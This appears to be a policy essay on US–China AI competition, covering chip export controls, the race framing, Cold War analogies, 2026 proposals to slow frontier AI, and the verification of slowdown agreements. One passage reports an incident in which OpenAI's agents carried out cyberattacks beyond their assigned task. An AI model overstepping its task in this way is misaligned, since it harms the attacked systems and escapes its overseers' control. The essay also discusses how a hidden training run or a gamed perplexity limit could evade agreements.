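Tarun Chhabra, testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He had helped establish the export controls on both as an adviser in Biden's White House, and he now thinks that administration moved too slowly.

The best evidence for his view is the large American lead in compute. Some evidence comes from people who wanted the controls lifted. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Graylin, who built technology businesses in China for 35 years, opposes broad controls in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* but accepts that limits on chipmaking tools have held back companies such as Huawei in the near term.

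Alvin Graylin's main objection to the chip controls is that the gap between the two countries' models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening them. Most of the estimates cited earlier are longer than that. But even if his figures are right, they can't show that the controls failed, because Chinese labs might have caught up completely if they had had all the chips they wanted.

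He also argues that a ban on American chips speeds up Chinese chipmaking. This is plausible, because under a ban, customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei, and their money and feedback help it improve its chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials came to agree, and hoped that H200 sales would slow China's push for independence.

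China's actions make that hope look optimistic. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Biden's controls, and in 2026 it discouraged its own companies from buying the H200. It will therefore probably keep building its own chips whatever Washington sells. However, the controls may have contributed to its distrust of American supplies, and lifting them wouldn't quickly restore its confidence.

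Banning chip sales to China raises demand for Chinese chips, but banning sales of chipmaking tools makes it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. Selling China the tools while denying it the chips would therefore be the worst combination for keeping the US lead.

The controls could also provoke retaliation. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Biden's national security adviser says officials considered this risk before announcing the 2022 rules and kept the list of controlled technologies short to avoid a large reaction. China imposed damaging limits on rare earths in 2025, after Trump raised tariffs to 145%, and Sullivan thinks the United States had to back down. He admits that his own administration hadn't done enough to reduce US dependence on Chinese rare earths.

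Graylin worries that each diplomatic channel closed over chips is "a safety conversation not happening". Beijing resents the controls, and in July 2026 it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Yet two months later the two governments agreed to talk about AI. Controls evidently don't prevent talks, though they may limit what the talks can achieve.

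### Two years or ten?

As Ding argued, export controls look better if AI changes the balance of power within two or three years than if it takes ten. An invented example shows why. Suppose that without controls, China would import 100 units of compute a year and make 10 itself, and that its own production would grow by 30% a year. With controls, it imports only 10 units a year, but Chinese factories have more customers and their production grows by 60% a year.

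| Years after the controls begin | China's yearly supply without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 20 |
| 2 | 117 | 36 |
| 5 | 137 | 115 |
| 6 | 148 | 178 |
| 10 | 238 | 1,110 |

After two years, the controls are cutting China's compute supply by more than two-thirds. After ten years, however, China has nearly five times as much compute as it would have had without the controls, and the US can no longer restrict most of it.

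The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If limits on tools kept Chinese production growing by 30% even with the extra customers, China would have 148 units after ten years, still well below 238. So far the limits seem to be working, since the analysis Anthropic cites projects a fall in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's in 2027.

The ten years also began in October 2022, with the first controls, so AI that transformed the balance of power in 2028 would arrive about six years in, close to the point where the table's two columns cross. Four years in, China is much further from that point than it is in the table.

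### Who benefits from the race framing?

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four gave examples in a summary for Transformer. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI's chief executive warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

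Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, also used the race framing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. His stated objection was that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, so the warnings about China may have mattered less than their prominence suggests.

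Those warnings were also fairly weak. China already reviews AI models before companies can offer them to the public, and Graylin calls its AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world. But China's rules are largely about political content, so they don't show how much a law on catastrophic risks would have burdened American labs.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such proposals the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that giving up safety rules for speed rests on three false assumptions: that the speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that getting ahead without them makes the country safer.

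On the first point, he says the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages like these seem to come from Arena's ratings and, as we saw, mean very little, but a lead of about half a year is short enough to support his argument.

Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow innovation comes mostly from environmental regulation, where a review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI rules could have different effects, depending on their design. A test that delays every model by a month shortens the leader's lead by one month in total, while a rule that slows its research by 10% shortens the lead by more than a month every year. SB 1047 would have been closer to a one-time delay.

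Abiri's third point is the strongest. A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is dangerous to Americans whichever country built it, and weaker rules make an accident or a theft more likely. This is an argument against removing safeguards, but it doesn't show that the United States should let China catch up.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". The framing plainly helps those firms, but a self-interested argument can still be sound. Nvidia says that America wins by selling chips widely, and Anthropic says that America wins by withholding them. Each position suits the company that holds it, and at least one may be right. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was close behind, its warning is not evidence of how close China is, and we have to look at the test results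 instead.

Critics of the framing have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded two of the research centers that shaped Biden's approach and is the main funder of Transformer, as the magazine discloses. Graylin's career has depended on trade between the US and China. These interests are a good reason to read the arguments more carefully, but they don't show whether the arguments are right.

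### The missile gap and the German bomb

In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and nobody has since found such a project.

The missile gap began in a similar way. In 1960 the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 long-range missiles by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50. Satellite photographs showed that even the lower estimate was far too high, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their own estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The American build-up still continued for years.

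The United States also overestimated its rival during the original Manhattan Project. Scientists who had fled Europe urged it to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany had given up on a quick bomb by 1942, and Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing how little it had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because it had lost its original purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to building one.

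These cases show that a project can outlast the fear that started it. They are a poor guide to China's abilities, though, because American officials had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had, while anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it. Outsiders therefore know fairly well that Chinese labs are somewhat more than half a year behind. The comparison fits China's intentions better, since outsiders can't tell from a model's test scores whether Beijing is planning a crash program.

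Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

### The 2026 debate on slowing down

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading labs wanted to go slower. An open letter published on July 28 asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

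The institute followed with a program that includes both racing and restraint. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says the United States should extend its lead over China to gain time to manage risks, and should speed up the technology needed to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other.

Dario Amodei took a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that more capable agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

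The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, the United States would keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China and act against distillation.

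Amodei sees the chip controls as consistent with the slowdown. He had told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were about even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward. On this view, having a lead allows a country to slow down.

Critics faulted the plan both for helping China and for trying to hold it back. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had just rejected the idea. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China. The first complaint is about slowing American labs, which would help China, and the second is about tightening chip controls, which would hurt it.

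Others distrusted Anthropic as the source of the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A company in first place has less to lose from a slowdown than its competitors do. Karpf concluded that the industry shouldn't police itself, which is an argument for laws.

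In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to keep its competitors out. The charge would be fair if the rules put heavy costs on small companies, but it is harder to make against a rule that applies only to frontier developers and would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

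On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

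exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as a random pick from eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. A limit on it would push labs to stop improving their models' text prediction and instead use reinforcement learning to make them better at research or hacking.

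### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have agreed to the channel for AI incidents and to further talks, but to little else. Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails" he announced in November, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, Voice of America reported.

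That is less definite than what Biden got from Xi in November 2024, when the White House said in writing that both leaders wanted people to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nothing published in 2026 commits either country to limit its models, slow down or admit inspectors. Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement, and that was still true in early December.

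The American side may not want an agreement yet. Earlier in the year, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". China could hardly sign on those terms.

### Would China slow down too?

If the United States slowed down alone, China would gradually catch up. A six-month American lead would disappear in two to three years if American labs delayed each yearly generation of models by two to three months and Chinese labs kept their present pace. But the lead would probably last somewhat longer, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to copy.

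The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, argues that a treaty wouldn't help. It says American companies would obey the treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. It also argues that because China is behind, its best outcome is for everyone else to slow down while it speeds up. The institute cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on arms control as precedents.

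The precedents are real, but they differ in what the other side could check. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret program under the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for inspections of missile bases and factories. The objection also assumes that Beijing has nothing to fear from its own AI, but Chinese officials have become more worried about losing control of it. A worried country could still cheat, so a slowdown would need verification.

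Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. A hidden run of 10^26 operations lasting 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s and perhaps 40 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, after two years the same result would take about 3,200 chips and less than 5 megawatts, an amount many ordinary factories use.

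They would need to know what the declared data centers were doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. They would also have to see the models that labs keep for their own use, which may be the most dangerous. This would mean letting a rival's experts, or someone both sides trusted, inspect companies that now redact their reports to protect their methods.

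Verification would have to catch cheating quickly, but not instantly. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed but China secretly continues at full speed, gaining half a month of progress on the United States every month. If inspectors discovered this after four months, a six-month American lead would have shrunk to four months. If the United States cheated instead, its lead would have grown to eight. China therefore needs stricter verification than the United States does, although American politicians talk most about being cheated. Both countries would need much faster detection if AI were close to improving itself without human help.

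Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026) suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might eventually be a model for AI. Inspectors under that treaty track uranium and plutonium, and AI inspectors could track chips. Part of the technology exists. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use software that can report where its processors are, and the Chip Security Act would legally require tracking or monitoring.

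Washington wants to use this technology to stop smuggling. The technology could also help verify an agreement, but it wouldn't cover chips that Huawei makes. If export controls push China to build its own chips, a future slowdown will be harder to verify.
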